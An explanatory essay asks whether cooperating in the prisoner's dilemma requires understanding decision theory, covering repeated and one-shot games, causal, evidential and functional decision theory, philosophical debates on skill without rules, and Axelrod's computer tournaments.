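# Does cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma require an understanding of decision theory?

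## The prisoner's dilemma and the theories that disagree about it

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both act selfishly than if neither does. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the story that gave the game its name, to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists at Stanford.

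In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the story (*Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can only get them token sentences on a firearms charge. The same choice arises without a prison when two people each prefer the other's cap to their own and must decide separately whether to hand theirs over.

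Game theorists call the move that helps the other player "cooperating" (staying silent, handing over the cap) and the selfish move "defecting". A common way to put numbers on the outcomes is this, with higher numbers better:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 3, other 3 | you 0, other 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, other 0 | you 1, other 1 |

### The case for defecting

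If the other player cooperates, you get 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the other player defects, you get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning that it gets you more whatever the other player does, so you don't need to predict their choice. The other player faces the same payoffs and can reason the same way. The result is mutual defection, which leaves you with 1 each when you could have had 3 each by cooperating.

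The argument only requires each player to know their own payoffs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Neither has to assume that the other is rational, selfish, or even paying attention.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. A player who switches to cooperation while the other defects drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could go from 3 to 5 by defecting, and the outcomes where only one player cooperates are not equilibria because that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting. Both players would gain by switching from mutual defection to cooperation together, and Flood and Dresher took the game as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

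Cooperation can still leave you better off if the other player's behaviour is linked to yours. The link may exist because the two of you will meet again, or because you are alike.

### When the players meet again

Players in a one-shot game play only once, while players in a repeated game can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. Suppose that after every round there is a chance *d* of another, and that your opponent follows the Grim strategy, which is to cooperate until the other player defects and then defect forever.

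If you always cooperate, you get 3 in every round that takes place. Weighting each round by the chance that the game lasts that long gives 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). If you defect now, you get 5 once and then 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperation does at least as well when

3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*),

and multiplying through by 1 − *d* turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, or *d* ≥ 1/2. The same number comes straight from the table as (5 − 3)/(5 − 1): what you gain today by defecting on a cooperator, divided by the distance between that payoff and the payoff of mutual defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, give the general rule as *g*/(1 + *g*), where *g* is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, measured in units of what mutual cooperation adds to mutual defection.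 Here both quantities are 2, so *g* is 1.

A game with a 1/2 chance of continuing after each round lasts only two rounds on average. The players' uncertainty about which round is the last matters more than the game's length. If both players know that the game will run for exactly a hundred rounds, round 100 is in effect a one-shot game and both defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

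The argument is valid, but it needs each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that even a small, mistaken suspicion that the other player copies one's last move is enough to support cooperation until near the end. The encyclopedia calls it somewhat unfortunate that cooperation here comes from a lack of knowledge rather than from some extra ability. More understanding may therefore not mean more cooperation.

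Cooperating becomes a good reply to Grim when the chance of another round reaches the threshold of 1/2, but your opponent may not be playing Grim. Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however likely another round is. If you think your opponent is equally likely to play Grim or always defect, then with these payoffs the chance of another round must be at least 3/5 for cooperating to be a good reply (using the formula in Dal Bó and Fréchette).

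Decision theorists agree on all of this, because your defection in a repeated game causes the other player's later defections, and a sensible player takes the effects of an action into account. Grim is also simple to play, since a player only has to remember whether the other has ever defected.

### When the other player is like you

A one-shot game has no later round in which to reward or punish. But suppose that you and the other player are alike, so that the other makes the same choice as you with probability *p*. If you cooperate, you both cooperate with probability *p* and you get 3, and otherwise you get 0. The average payoff given that you cooperate is therefore 3*p*. If you defect, you both defect with probability *p* and you get 1, and otherwise you get 5. The average payoff given that you defect is *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p*.

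| Chance that the other matches you | Average that goes with cooperating | Average that goes with defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 5/7 (about 0.71) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 3*p* exceeds 5 − 4*p*, which happens when *p* is above 5/7. Fischer and Savranevski (2023) derive the general formula for this threshold in *The effect of similarity perceptions on human cooperation and confrontation*. The threshold is (T − S)/(T − S + R − P), where T is the lone defector's payoff, R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P is the payoff for mutual defection and S is the lone cooperator's payoff.

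The threshold varies a good deal with the stakes. With prison terms of 0, 1, 2 and 3 years, each year equally bad, it is 75%, the figure also given in the essay *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis considered a version in which defecting earns you a thousand dollars and the other player's cooperation earns you a million. He put the threshold there at 50.05%, which a partner could meet by predicting your choice only slightly better than a coin toss.

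A partner might match your cooperation more reliably than your defection, or the reverse, so the two probabilities can differ. If *a* is the chance that the other cooperates given that you do, and *b* is the chance that the other defects given that you do, cooperation has the higher expected payoff when 3*a* + 4*b* is more than 5. If the two choices are independent, *a* and *b* add up to 1, so 3*a* + 4*b* is at most 4 and defection has the higher expected payoff.

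All of this is arithmetic. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is a reason to cooperate.

### Three theories and an exact copy

A decision theory is an account of how someone with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. The three theories that matter most here all recommend the action with the highest expected payoff, meaning the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They differ in which probabilities they use to work out what would happen if you took a given action.

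The difference is clearest in a game against an exact copy of yourself. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes this game with a computer program as the player. The two copies are in separate rooms and exchange no messages. You can see that your opponent runs the same source code, so you know that you will both act alike, but you can only find out what the code does by making up your mind.

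According to causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Your choice has no effect on what the copy does in the other room, so a causal theorist uses the same probability *q* that the copy cooperates when evaluating both options. Cooperating is then worth 3*q*, and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*. Defecting is better by 1 + *q*, whatever *q* is. This is the dominance argument with probabilities added. The causal theorist defects, the copy does the same, and each gets 1.

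According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news, including what it would tell you about others' choices. If you learned that you had cooperated, you would also learn that your copy had and that you were getting 3, whereas learning that you had defected would tell you that you were getting 1. The evidential theorist sets *p* at 1 and cooperates.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out the newest of the three theories, functional decision theory, in their 2017 paper *Functional Decision Theory*. Under this theory, you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever it is run. The paper's reasoning begins, "My twin and I follow the same course of reasoning—this one." If this reasoning ends in cooperation, both copies cooperate and get 3 each. If it ends in defection,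 both defect and get 1 each, so it ends in cooperation because 3 is more than 1.

MacDermott and colleagues suggest seeing functional decision theory as a modified form of causal decision theory. Unlike causal theorists, who pick an act, its followers pick a rule for deciding, and they count logical as well as physical dependence. Changing how your own machine turns its code into behaviour has no physical effect on your copy's machine, but both machines run what is logically a single piece of code, and if that code did something different, it would do so in both rooms.

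Functional and evidential theorists both cooperate against an exact copy, so they need a different case to tell them apart. A common example is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer. On the standard reading, an evidential theorist who enjoys smoking gives it up, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Causal and functional theorists smoke, because their decision doesn't affect whether they have the lesion, and the lesion isn't running a copy of their reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, then, an evidential theorist can count any correlation with the other player, while a functional theorist counts only correlation that comes from both players computing the same thing, or nearly the same thing.

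Functional decision theory can recommend cooperation even when the players' decisions are only partly correlated. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) treats a case in which the correlation is 80%, and has the functional theorist assume that the opponent will make the same choice with probability 0.8. With the payoffs above, the expected payoff is 2.4 for cooperating and 1.8 for defecting, so the functional theorist cooperates. Against a causal theorist, who defects regardless, the functional theorist defects too.

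The theory requires you to imagine your decision function giving a different output on the same input. Logic fixes that output, so this is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 is something other than 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares, who invented the theory, concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and they call this its main drawback compared with causal decision theory. *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma*, a Technically Exists blog essay sympathetic to the theory, adds the practical point that there is a known method for building the purely causal models that causal decision theory needs, but no general method for building the models that functional decision theory needs.

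### Why the causal theorist is unmoved

Causal theorists accept the arithmetic that leads to 5/7 but deny that the result bears on what to do. The *p* in it is a conditional probability, which measures how strongly your choice is evidence about the other player's choice. Causal theorists instead use the probability that the other player would cooperate if you did. When your choice has no influence on the other player's, that is the same as the probability that the other player cooperates.

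Lewis took this position, and thought it rational to defect however alike the two players are and however certain they are that they will choose alike. Each of them, he wrote, "would be ratted on or not regardless of whether he ratted". He also saw that the same disagreement had already arisen over Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take a second box, which visibly contains a thousand. Some people would leave the thousand because those who leave it usually find the million, while others would take it because the million is already there or it isn't. Lewis argued that the other prisoner stands in for the predictor, so that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side.

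An obvious complaint about causal decision theory is that its followers end up poorer. Two causal theorists, each facing a copy, get 1 each, while two evidential theorists get 3 each. Causal theorists usually answer the same complaint about Newcomb's problem by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, a reply Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher James Joyce. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that one can invent a situation to reward any foolish rule, such as always taking the option that comes first in the alphabet. But they count a problem as unfair only when it pays people according to how they decide, whereas the payoffs in Newcomb's problem depend only on what people do or what a predictor expects them to do.

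I don't think either side can win by pointing at the payoffs, and Lewis had already granted that people who cooperate with like-minded partners will probably find that their partners cooperate too. The two sides disagree about which comparison should be used to judge a choice. If we compare people who cooperate with people who defect, the cooperators do better. If we instead compare a single player's two options while holding the other player's choice fixed, defecting always does better.

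Rationality and symmetry alone don't establish that players should cooperate, although a popular argument says they do. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that two fully rational players in a symmetric game must choose alike and know this, so they are choosing between 3 each and 1 each. Douglas Hofstadter, who tested the same idea on people, called it superrationality. He held that players who know they reason alike should choose as if choosing for both. But symmetry only shows that the players will make the same choice. Two causal decision theorists also make the same choice when they both defect, and they can foresee this without changing their minds. The argument persuades those who already accept that a link between the players' choices is a reason to act even when neither choice influences the other. It also requires common knowledge that the players reason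 alike. As a reply to the essay objects, a player could otherwise profess the right theory and then defect while the other cooperates.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, finds no consensus on which theory is right after decades of debate, and complains that authors often declare one theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. So "understanding decision theory" cannot simply mean having learned the right answer. Someone may understand all three theories and still defect against an exact copy of themselves because they accept a theory that recommends it.

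### Knowing, endorsing, implementing, conforming

That possibility makes it necessary to separate four ways in which a player can stand to a theory.

Someone knows a theory if they can state it and work out what it recommends. Lewis knew evidential decision theory in this sense, though he rejected it. He calculated to four decimal places how alike the players must be for the theory to favour cooperation.

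Endorsing a theory means believing that it gives the right advice. Yudkowsky and Soares endorse functional decision theory, although they cannot yet say in general how to carry out the reasoning it calls for. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a set of test questions for language models, each labelled "capability" or "attitude" to distinguish knowing a theory from endorsing it. A question about two exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma, with "cooperate" and "defect" as the answers, is labelled "attitude".

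An agent implements a theory when it chooses by carrying out the theory's calculation, whether or not it can state the theory. For example, a program of a few lines can implement evidential decision theory for this one game by taking *p* as input, computing 3*p* and 5 − 4*p*, and outputting the action with the larger value, though it could not explain the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this when they note that the formula for evidential decision theory can serve as advice to a person or as a procedure for a machine. Sjölander likewise defines an agent that follows a theory by how its beliefs determine its action, and does not require the agent to be able to write down the definition.

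A person conforms to a theory by choosing what it recommends, for whatever reason. In experiments, real twins cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma more often than strangers do. If a pair of twins is alike enough to pass the 5/7 mark, evidential decision theory recommends that they cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that there seems to be no suggestion that twins cooperate because of the evidential argument. They would also conform to the theory if they cooperated out of affection.

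Conforming is the easiest of the four to observe and the least informative. A program that always cooperates conforms to evidential and functional decision theory when it plays a copy of itself. But it also cooperates with a program that always defects, for a payoff of 0, when both theories recommend defection. To find out whether a player's cooperation depends on how the other's choice is tied to its own, an observer has to change the partner and see whether the player's choice changes too.

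### Where the understanding might sit

Escaping mutual defection might require the player to understand decision theory, so that it recognizes that the other player reasons the same way and acts on this. It might instead require only the player's programmer to work out the theory and write a simple program that carries it out, such as one that reads its opponent's code before choosing. Or it might not require anyone to understand the theory, if natural selection, habit or trial and error can produce players that cooperate with the right partners.

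The answer may well differ between repeated and one-shot games. In a repeated game, the penalty for defecting comes in later rounds, so a player can experience it without having foreseen it, and it matters under every theory. A one-shot game between players who care only about their own payoffs has no such penalty. Cooperating can then benefit a player only through the link between the two players' choices, so either someone has to recognise that link or some process has to produce players whose choices respond to it without anyone recognising it.

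## Arguments about whether following a theory requires knowing it

A player can understand the prisoner's dilemma more or less deeply. It helps to separate four levels:

1. **Knowing what the outcomes are worth.** The player can read the payoff table. It prefers 5 to 3, 3 to 1 and 1 to 0, and sees that if both players had to end up with the same payoff, 3 each would be better than 1 each.
2. **Seeing the trap.** The player also notices that the other player is hoping for the 5, and that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It would like to avoid that outcome and may sense that it should cooperate with an exact copy of itself, but it has no general account of when to cooperate.
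3. **Knowing a theory.** The player can state a formal account of when to cooperate and when to take advantage of a partner. It may still be unable to carry out the calculation, which in some cases may be beyond any computer.
4. **Acting on the theory.** The player's choice really does come out of such a calculation. The calculation draws on an accurate picture of the other player, who can check that the choice comes about in this way.

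For people, the hard step is going from knowing a theory to acting on it. Suppose that you and a stranger have both studied functional decision theory, both accept it, and are about to play once. Each of you must judge how the other will actually decide, but you can't observe each other's reasoning, and someone who plans to defect has a strong reason to profess the theory. If you each put the chance of making the same choice at only 0.6, that is below the threshold of 5/7, so the theory recommends that you both defect.

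If you both cooperate anyway, you might think your shared understanding was the reason, when you cooperated because you are both friendly people or would have been ashamed to defect.

The levels of understanding don't always build on one another. Someone can recognize the dilemma without knowing any formal theory, and a short program can act on a theory without understanding even the payoffs, though its programmer may have understood both. People probably have to know a theory before they can deliberately act on it.

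### What the claim amounts to

People often cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas without having heard of decision theory. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guesses that a majority of ordinary people, though not a large one, would cooperate with a twin.

Someone who thinks understanding matters can accept all this and make the narrower claim that *robust* cooperation *for reasons of decision theory* requires either the player or its programmers to understand the theory. A sceptic can reply that even the programmers may not need to understand it, if natural selection or a lucky search can produce the right program.

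Part of the narrower claim is true by definition. If cooperating "for reasons of decision theory" means that someone grasped those reasons and acted on them, then someone had to understand them. An evolved player that behaved in exactly the same way wouldn't count under this definition, regardless of any experimental result.

To make a claim about the world, we have to describe the cooperation without mentioning understanding. We can call cooperation theory-based if the player cooperates because its choice depends on how the other's choice is tied to its own, and not from kindness, habit or fear of retaliation. We can call it robust if the player never cooperates while the other defects, and can achieve cooperation with partners that aren't exact copies of it. An observer can test for both by changing the partner.

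The empirical claim, then, is that every case of robust, theory-based cooperation depends on someone who understood the theory. One clear counterexample would refute it. A more cautious version, that such cooperation rarely arises without anyone understanding the theory, would survive a few counterexamples, but its defenders would have to say how many would refute it.

They would also have to say what a programmer must understand. A programmer who has never heard of evidential or functional decision theory might write a learning algorithm, set the payoffs and leave it to run. If this produced robust cooperators, the programmer's understanding of the algorithm would not be enough, because the relevant understanding is of why a link between the players' choices could make cooperation the better option.

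Functional decision theory doesn't require a partner to understand decision theory. An agent that follows it can cooperate with any partner whose responses match the theory's in the relevant cases, whether those responses come from a proof, an instinct or a lookup table.

### Skill without rules

Before anyone had described the prisoner's dilemma, philosophers were already arguing about whether acting well requires consulting a theory. Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, attacked the doctrine that an action is intelligent only if the person considers a rule or principle and is guided by it. He imagined a clever chess player who gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it.

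Further maxims about how to apply the maxims would only raise the same problem again, because considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. If doing anything well required first considering a rule well, nobody could ever start, so some skills must work without instructions. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, makes the point with assembly instructions, which are useless to someone who doesn't already know what a screwdriver is and how to use it.

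Ryle's other main example is logic. People made good arguments before Aristotle formalized logic, and a sharp pupil who has never heard of formal logic may argue better than a dull one who knows the formulas by heart. The sharp pupil resembles a player that cooperates with the right partners but can't say why, while the dull one resembles someone who can explain functional decision theory but can't carry it out with a real partner.

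Some philosophers hold, against Ryle, that skill is a kind of factual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes a reply to Ryle from Carl Ginet. When you leave a room, you show that you know the door will open if you turn the knob and push, but you needn't put this into words, even silently. Ginet concludes that Ryle's argument shows only that people can use knowledge without contemplating it, which is compatible with the factual view. If so, a cooperator doesn't have to consult a theory, but might still need to know it in some unspoken form.

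The claim that cooperation requires knowledge can be strong or weak, depending on what counts as having that knowledge. The encyclopedia also describes Carlotta Pavese's proposal, which compares practical knowledge to a computer program that breaks a task into steps the system can carry out. On a generous reading, a five-line program that cooperates with the right partners would know how to cooperate. The claim would then be true, but it would no longer imply that anyone can state a theory.

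Ryle's argument shows that some intelligent actions must be done without stated rules, but it doesn't show which ones. Many people argue well without having studied logic, but few solve quadratic equations without having studied algebra, and Ryle's argument doesn't show which of these robust cooperation is more like.

### Competence without comprehension

*Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"*, by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, takes its title from a nineteenth-century critic of Darwin who thought it absurd that a perfect and beautiful machine could come about without a maker who knew how to make it. Dennett thinks Darwin showed that this can happen, and that Alan Turing showed something similar about arithmetic. Before Turing, "computers" were people, who had to understand mathematics to do their jobs. Turing realised that a machine could do the same work without understanding it.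 In *A Perfect and Beautiful Machine*, Dennett calls what both men discovered "competence without comprehension".

Turing's machines are counterexamples only to the idea that whoever performs a task must understand it, since Turing, who designed them, understood a great deal. Darwin's examples also count against the idea that a designer must understand the task. A Prospect review of one of Dennett's books mentions the kingfisher, which times its dive and allows for the way water bends light. The bird knows no optics, and it had no designer.

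Dennett also holds that there can be a reason for what an animal does even if nothing has ever represented that reason. He writes that "there were reasons long before there were reason-representers" (quoted in the Christian Research Institute's *Dennett's Project*). On this view, an animal might cooperate with its own kind for exactly the reason an evidential or functional decision theorist would give, even if that reason had never occurred to anyone.

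That shows only that such an animal could exist. A kingfisher that misjudges the angle goes hungry, but a player that defects in a one-shot game always gets more than it would have by cooperating with the same partner. Whether selection favours any decision theory is therefore a separate question.

### Standards and procedures

Moral philosophers, for example in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, separate the criterion of right and wrong from the procedure for making everyday decisions. Under consequentialism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes it, whether an act is right depends only on consequences. A person can accept this criterion without consciously using it, so they need not calculate the consequences of each option before deciding. Brad Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should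 recommend a decision procedure made up mostly of rules.

A decision theory can also be either a standard for judging choices or a procedure for making them. In the procedural form of causal decision theory, the player estimates the effects of each option and picks the best. The causal standard can favor building players that don't follow this procedure. For example, a causal theorist designing two identical programs to play each other would make them cooperate, because the design affects what both programs do.

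Philosophers call a standard "self-effacing" if it implies that people should decide by some other method. In ethics, they don't usually treat this as proof that the standard is wrong. Critics of causal decision theory are more inclined to count it against the theory, partly because of the method the theory seems to lead to. If causal theorists could rewrite their own decision rules today, they would want to cooperate with copies of themselves made tomorrow, whose behaviour the new rule will affect, but would have no reason to start cooperating with copies made yesterday, which it can't affect.

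Whether following a theory requires knowing it depends on what "following" means. An agent conforms to a theory if it meets the theory's standard, and implements the theory if it runs the theory's procedure. It can do either without knowing the theory. Knowing the theory is most useful to someone who has to choose a procedure, for themselves or for a machine.

Knowing decision theory could even make it harder to cooperate. Hooker warns that it can be problematic to prescribe rules as a procedure for making choices while denying them any place in the standard for judging those choices. For example, someone might adopt the rule of cooperating with people like themselves but judge individual choices by the causal standard. Each time they played, they would see that breaking the rule would pay better. Someone who had picked up the same rule as a habit, and never thought about it, might find it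 easier to keep.

### Honour as an approximation

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that people can follow something like functional decision theory without its metaphysics. They can commit, now and for good, to doing whatever it would have been best to commit to in advance.

One of its examples is a puzzle called Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying of thirst in a desert with no money on you. A driver who is nearly perfect at predicting people will take you to town, but only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 once you arrive, when paying will gain you nothing. He leaves you in the desert if you are the sort of person who would refuse to pay, and rescues you if you would feel unable to break faith with him. The essay's hitchhiker explains the payment as a matter of character, and only afterwards notices that this character is the reason for the rescue.

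The essay calls dispositions and rules leaky human approximations of the theoretical ideal. Honour and friendliness may be approximations of this kind, produced by natural selection. If so, it would be a mistake to contrast cooperating out of honour with cooperating for reasons of decision theory, because honour would be how people carry out the theory.

Showing that honourable people prosper would not be enough to support this, because honour also benefits people through reputation and repeated dealings, which causal decision theory already takes into account. Useful evidence would come from cases where a feeling that approximates the theory would lead to a different choice from a feeling with some other origin.

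- **A more or less similar partner.** An experimenter could keep affection constant and vary how reliably the partner's choice matches the player's. If the feelings approximate evidential or functional theory, people should cooperate more as the match gets more reliable. With the usual payoffs the change should come at around 5/7, and with David Lewis's stakes at just over half.
- **A partner whose choice is known.** Suppose the player learns that the partner has already cooperated. An evidential theorist now defects and takes 5 instead of 3, because the player's own choice is no longer news about the partner's. An honourable person returns the favour.
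- **A partner who always cooperates.** A functional theorist would normally defect and take the 5. A friendly person would not.

An experimenter who sees someone cooperate with an unconditional cooperator can't conclude that the person is departing from functional decision theory, unless the person knew that no one else's behaviour depended on that choice. Suppose that one partner in ten always cooperates, and that the rest cooperate only with players who cooperate with them *and* would not exploit the unconditional cooperators. Suppose too that they can tell who these players are. A player who exploits nobody gets 3 from every partner. A player who exploits the unconditional cooperators gets 5 from a tenth of partners and at best 1 from the others, an average of at most 1.4. Functional decision theory therefore recommends cooperating with the unconditional cooperators. If they make up a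 fraction *r* of all partners, exploiting them gives a higher average only when 1 + 4*r* is more than 3, which requires *r* to be more than half.

Even if people passed all these tests, the claim that the feelings *evolved* as approximations would need evidence about their history. It would be true only if the feelings spread because of links between choices within single encounters, and not mainly because our ancestors kept meeting the same people.

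### Whether designers need the theory

Some researchers who study decision theory for AI safety think that players may not need to understand decision theory even if the people who design them do. These researchers don't expect anyone to write a decision theory into an AI system, and they don't mind if a system comes to reason well by accident, as long as it stays safe and open to inspection.

One argument compares decision theory with probability theory. Natural selection produced humans, who can reason about probabilities, without using probability theory, and engineers might build a machine that can do the same, also without the theory, given enough trial and error. But they would have little idea which designs to try, couldn't predict how a design would behave by looking at it, and would struggle to find the root cause when it failed. Similarly, building a rocket involves little of the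 work that went into discovering the law of gravity, but it is much easier for someone who knows the law.

This argument is about foresight, and it allows that a programmer who doesn't know the theory might still write a program that cooperates robustly. If the programmer tests a program against its own copy and sees both get 3, the program might cooperate with everyone, only with exact copies, or with any partner whose choice depends suitably on its own. The test can't distinguish these possibilities, but someone who knew the theory would know which partner to try next.

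Theory can also explain failures that look like stupidity. Suppose two players can check each other's rules, and each suspects the other of following this one: cooperate one time in a hundred if the other player follows the same rule, and otherwise always defect. A player who believes this does best to adopt the rule too. If both follow it, choosing independently, each averages about 1.03, while a player who departs from it faces constant defection and gets at most 1. Each player is right about the other, yet both do barely better than they would under mutual defection. A designer who saw only the scores might try to make the players cleverer, but each is already making the best reply to the other.

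One objection is that the theory may not apply to the systems people build. Newer work in decision theory does little to explain AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, or OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and ordinary machine learning explains them better. The first very powerful systems may be just as far from the theory's ideal reasoners, and may arrive before the theory is finished. Someone who accepts this objection can still think that people will need the theory later, for systems far more capable than humans, and that earlier systems could help complete it.

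One reply is that older theories, such as probability theory, game theory and causal decision theory, had a lot to do with how people learned to build game-playing systems. Newer theories might have a similar influence if they succeed, although that influence would have to come soon enough to make a difference.

gsastry, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, suggests two intuitions that may lie behind the case for theory. One is that an ideal reasoner might be like a Carnot engine, the theoretical heat engine that sets a limit on the efficiency of real ones. The other is that a capable agent would avoid "money pumps", series of trades that leave it worse off by its own lights, and so would come to act more like an ideal agent. A sceptic can doubt that there is any such ideal reasoner, or that anyone will describe it in time to be useful. And an agent can avoid money pumps without calculating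 expected payoffs internally, in which case it conforms to the theory without implementing it.

A designer might also need some mathematics but no decision theory. When a program's rule affects how others treat it, the designer can work out which combinations of rules are stable and the payoffs each produces, without deciding which choice is rational. The designer would then understand why the program cooperates, and could remain neutral between causal and evidential decision theory.

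These positions lead to different expectations about who will cooperate, and when:

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The player must understand the theory | Only players who can explain the theory show robust, theory-based cooperation | A simple program or an animal that shows it |
| The player or its programmer must understand the theory | Simple programs can show it, but only if someone who understood the theory wrote them | Selection or learning that produces it, in a setup made by people who don't know the theory |
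| Nobody needs to understand the theory | Selection or trial and error can produce it | Repeated failure of these processes where programs written by theorists succeed |
| Understanding is not enough | People who know the theory often fail to cooperate in one-shot games, and do better when they can check how the other decides | Strangers who know the theory and cooperate robustly with no means of checking |
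| Honour and friendliness approximate the theory | People's cooperation varies with the link between choices, even when affection and reputation stay the same | Cooperation that varies only with affection and reputation |
| Designers need the theory for foresight | Designers without it produce players that fail with new partners in ways the designers didn't expect | Designers without it who predict and repair failures equally well |
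| The theory doesn't help with the systems people build | Developers who know it are no better at predicting how a trained system will play | Developers who use it to find failures that others miss |

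## Computer tournaments and simulated evolution

A computer program can play the prisoner's dilemma without understanding it, so only its programmer's understanding could matter. In a simulation of evolution, nobody writes the strategies. Researchers have used both hand-written programs and simulated evolution to study how players escape mutual defection, mostly in repeated games.

### Axelrod's tournaments

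In 1979 Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, invited experts on the prisoner's dilemma to send him programs for playing it. He received fourteen, from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists, and added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds with each of the others and with a copy of itself, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. The program with the highest total score won. Two programs that always cooperated would each get 600 points from a match, and two that always defected would each get 200.

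The winner was tit for tat, entered by Anatol Rapoport, a psychologist and philosopher at the University of Toronto. The strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match. Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, notes that it was also the shortest entry and that the longest ran to 77 lines.

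Axelrod then held a second tournament, which he advertised in magazines for computer hobbyists, and sent every entrant a detailed analysis of the first. There were 62 entries, and Axelrod (1980), in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, stresses that entrants could take the earlier lessons into account. They included a ten-year-old and the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith. Entrants didn't know how long a match would last, because under the rules each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last. Anyone could enter any program, including someone else's, but only Rapoport entered tit for tat, which won again.

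### What the experts' knowledge was worth

The entrants to the first tournament knew that each match would last exactly 200 rounds. Backward induction therefore recommended defecting from the start, but a program that did so would have earned only 204 points from tit for tat (5 once, then 1 in each of 199 rounds). Apparently nobody entered one. Tit for tat would have scored 199 against it, and its lowest score in the results, which Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reprint in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, was 225. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol.)

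Judging by the scores, two programs defected against tit for tat only in the last two rounds. This gained them nothing, because they got 5 points and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, for the same total of 600. Defecting only in the last round would have brought them 602.

Johann Joss, a Swiss mathematician, entered a version of tit for tat that defected one time in ten when the other player had just cooperated. Against tit for tat, its first unprovoked defection started the two programs retaliating in turn. The next one made both defect for the rest of the match. Joss's program won 230 to 225, but each program would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

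Axelrod called a program "nice" if it was never the first to defect, at least until the last few rounds. The eight nice programs took the top eight places. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401.

The entry most like a decision theorist came tenth. Leslie Downing's program estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after the program cooperated and after it defected, then made the choice that would score highest in the long run. It initially put both chances at one half, which implied that the other player's behaviour didn't depend on its own. Defection is the best choice against such a player, so the program defected in the first two rounds, and many of the others punished it. With more optimistic initial estimates, it would have won easily. Its way of choosing was reasonable, but its initial estimates were wrong, and a decision theory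 doesn't supply those.

Knowing how the first tournament had gone did not help entrants much in the second. Axelrod had told them that tit for two tats, which only retaliates after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. Maynard Smith entered it and came 24th. Two people entered a revised version of Downing's program that would also have won the first tournament, and both finished in the bottom half. Some entrants had concluded from Axelrod's analysis that they should be forgiving, and others that they should exploit forgiving programs. The exploiters hurt the forgiving programs but did poorly themselves, because they provoked too much retaliation from the other programs.

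Professors did no better than the other entrants to the second tournament. Expertise may still have helped the man who entered tit for tat to pick a good simple rule and not complicate it. He was one of the leading researchers on the game and had discussed the strategy in a 1965 book. But the other experts had much the same knowledge, and many of them wrote less successful strategies.

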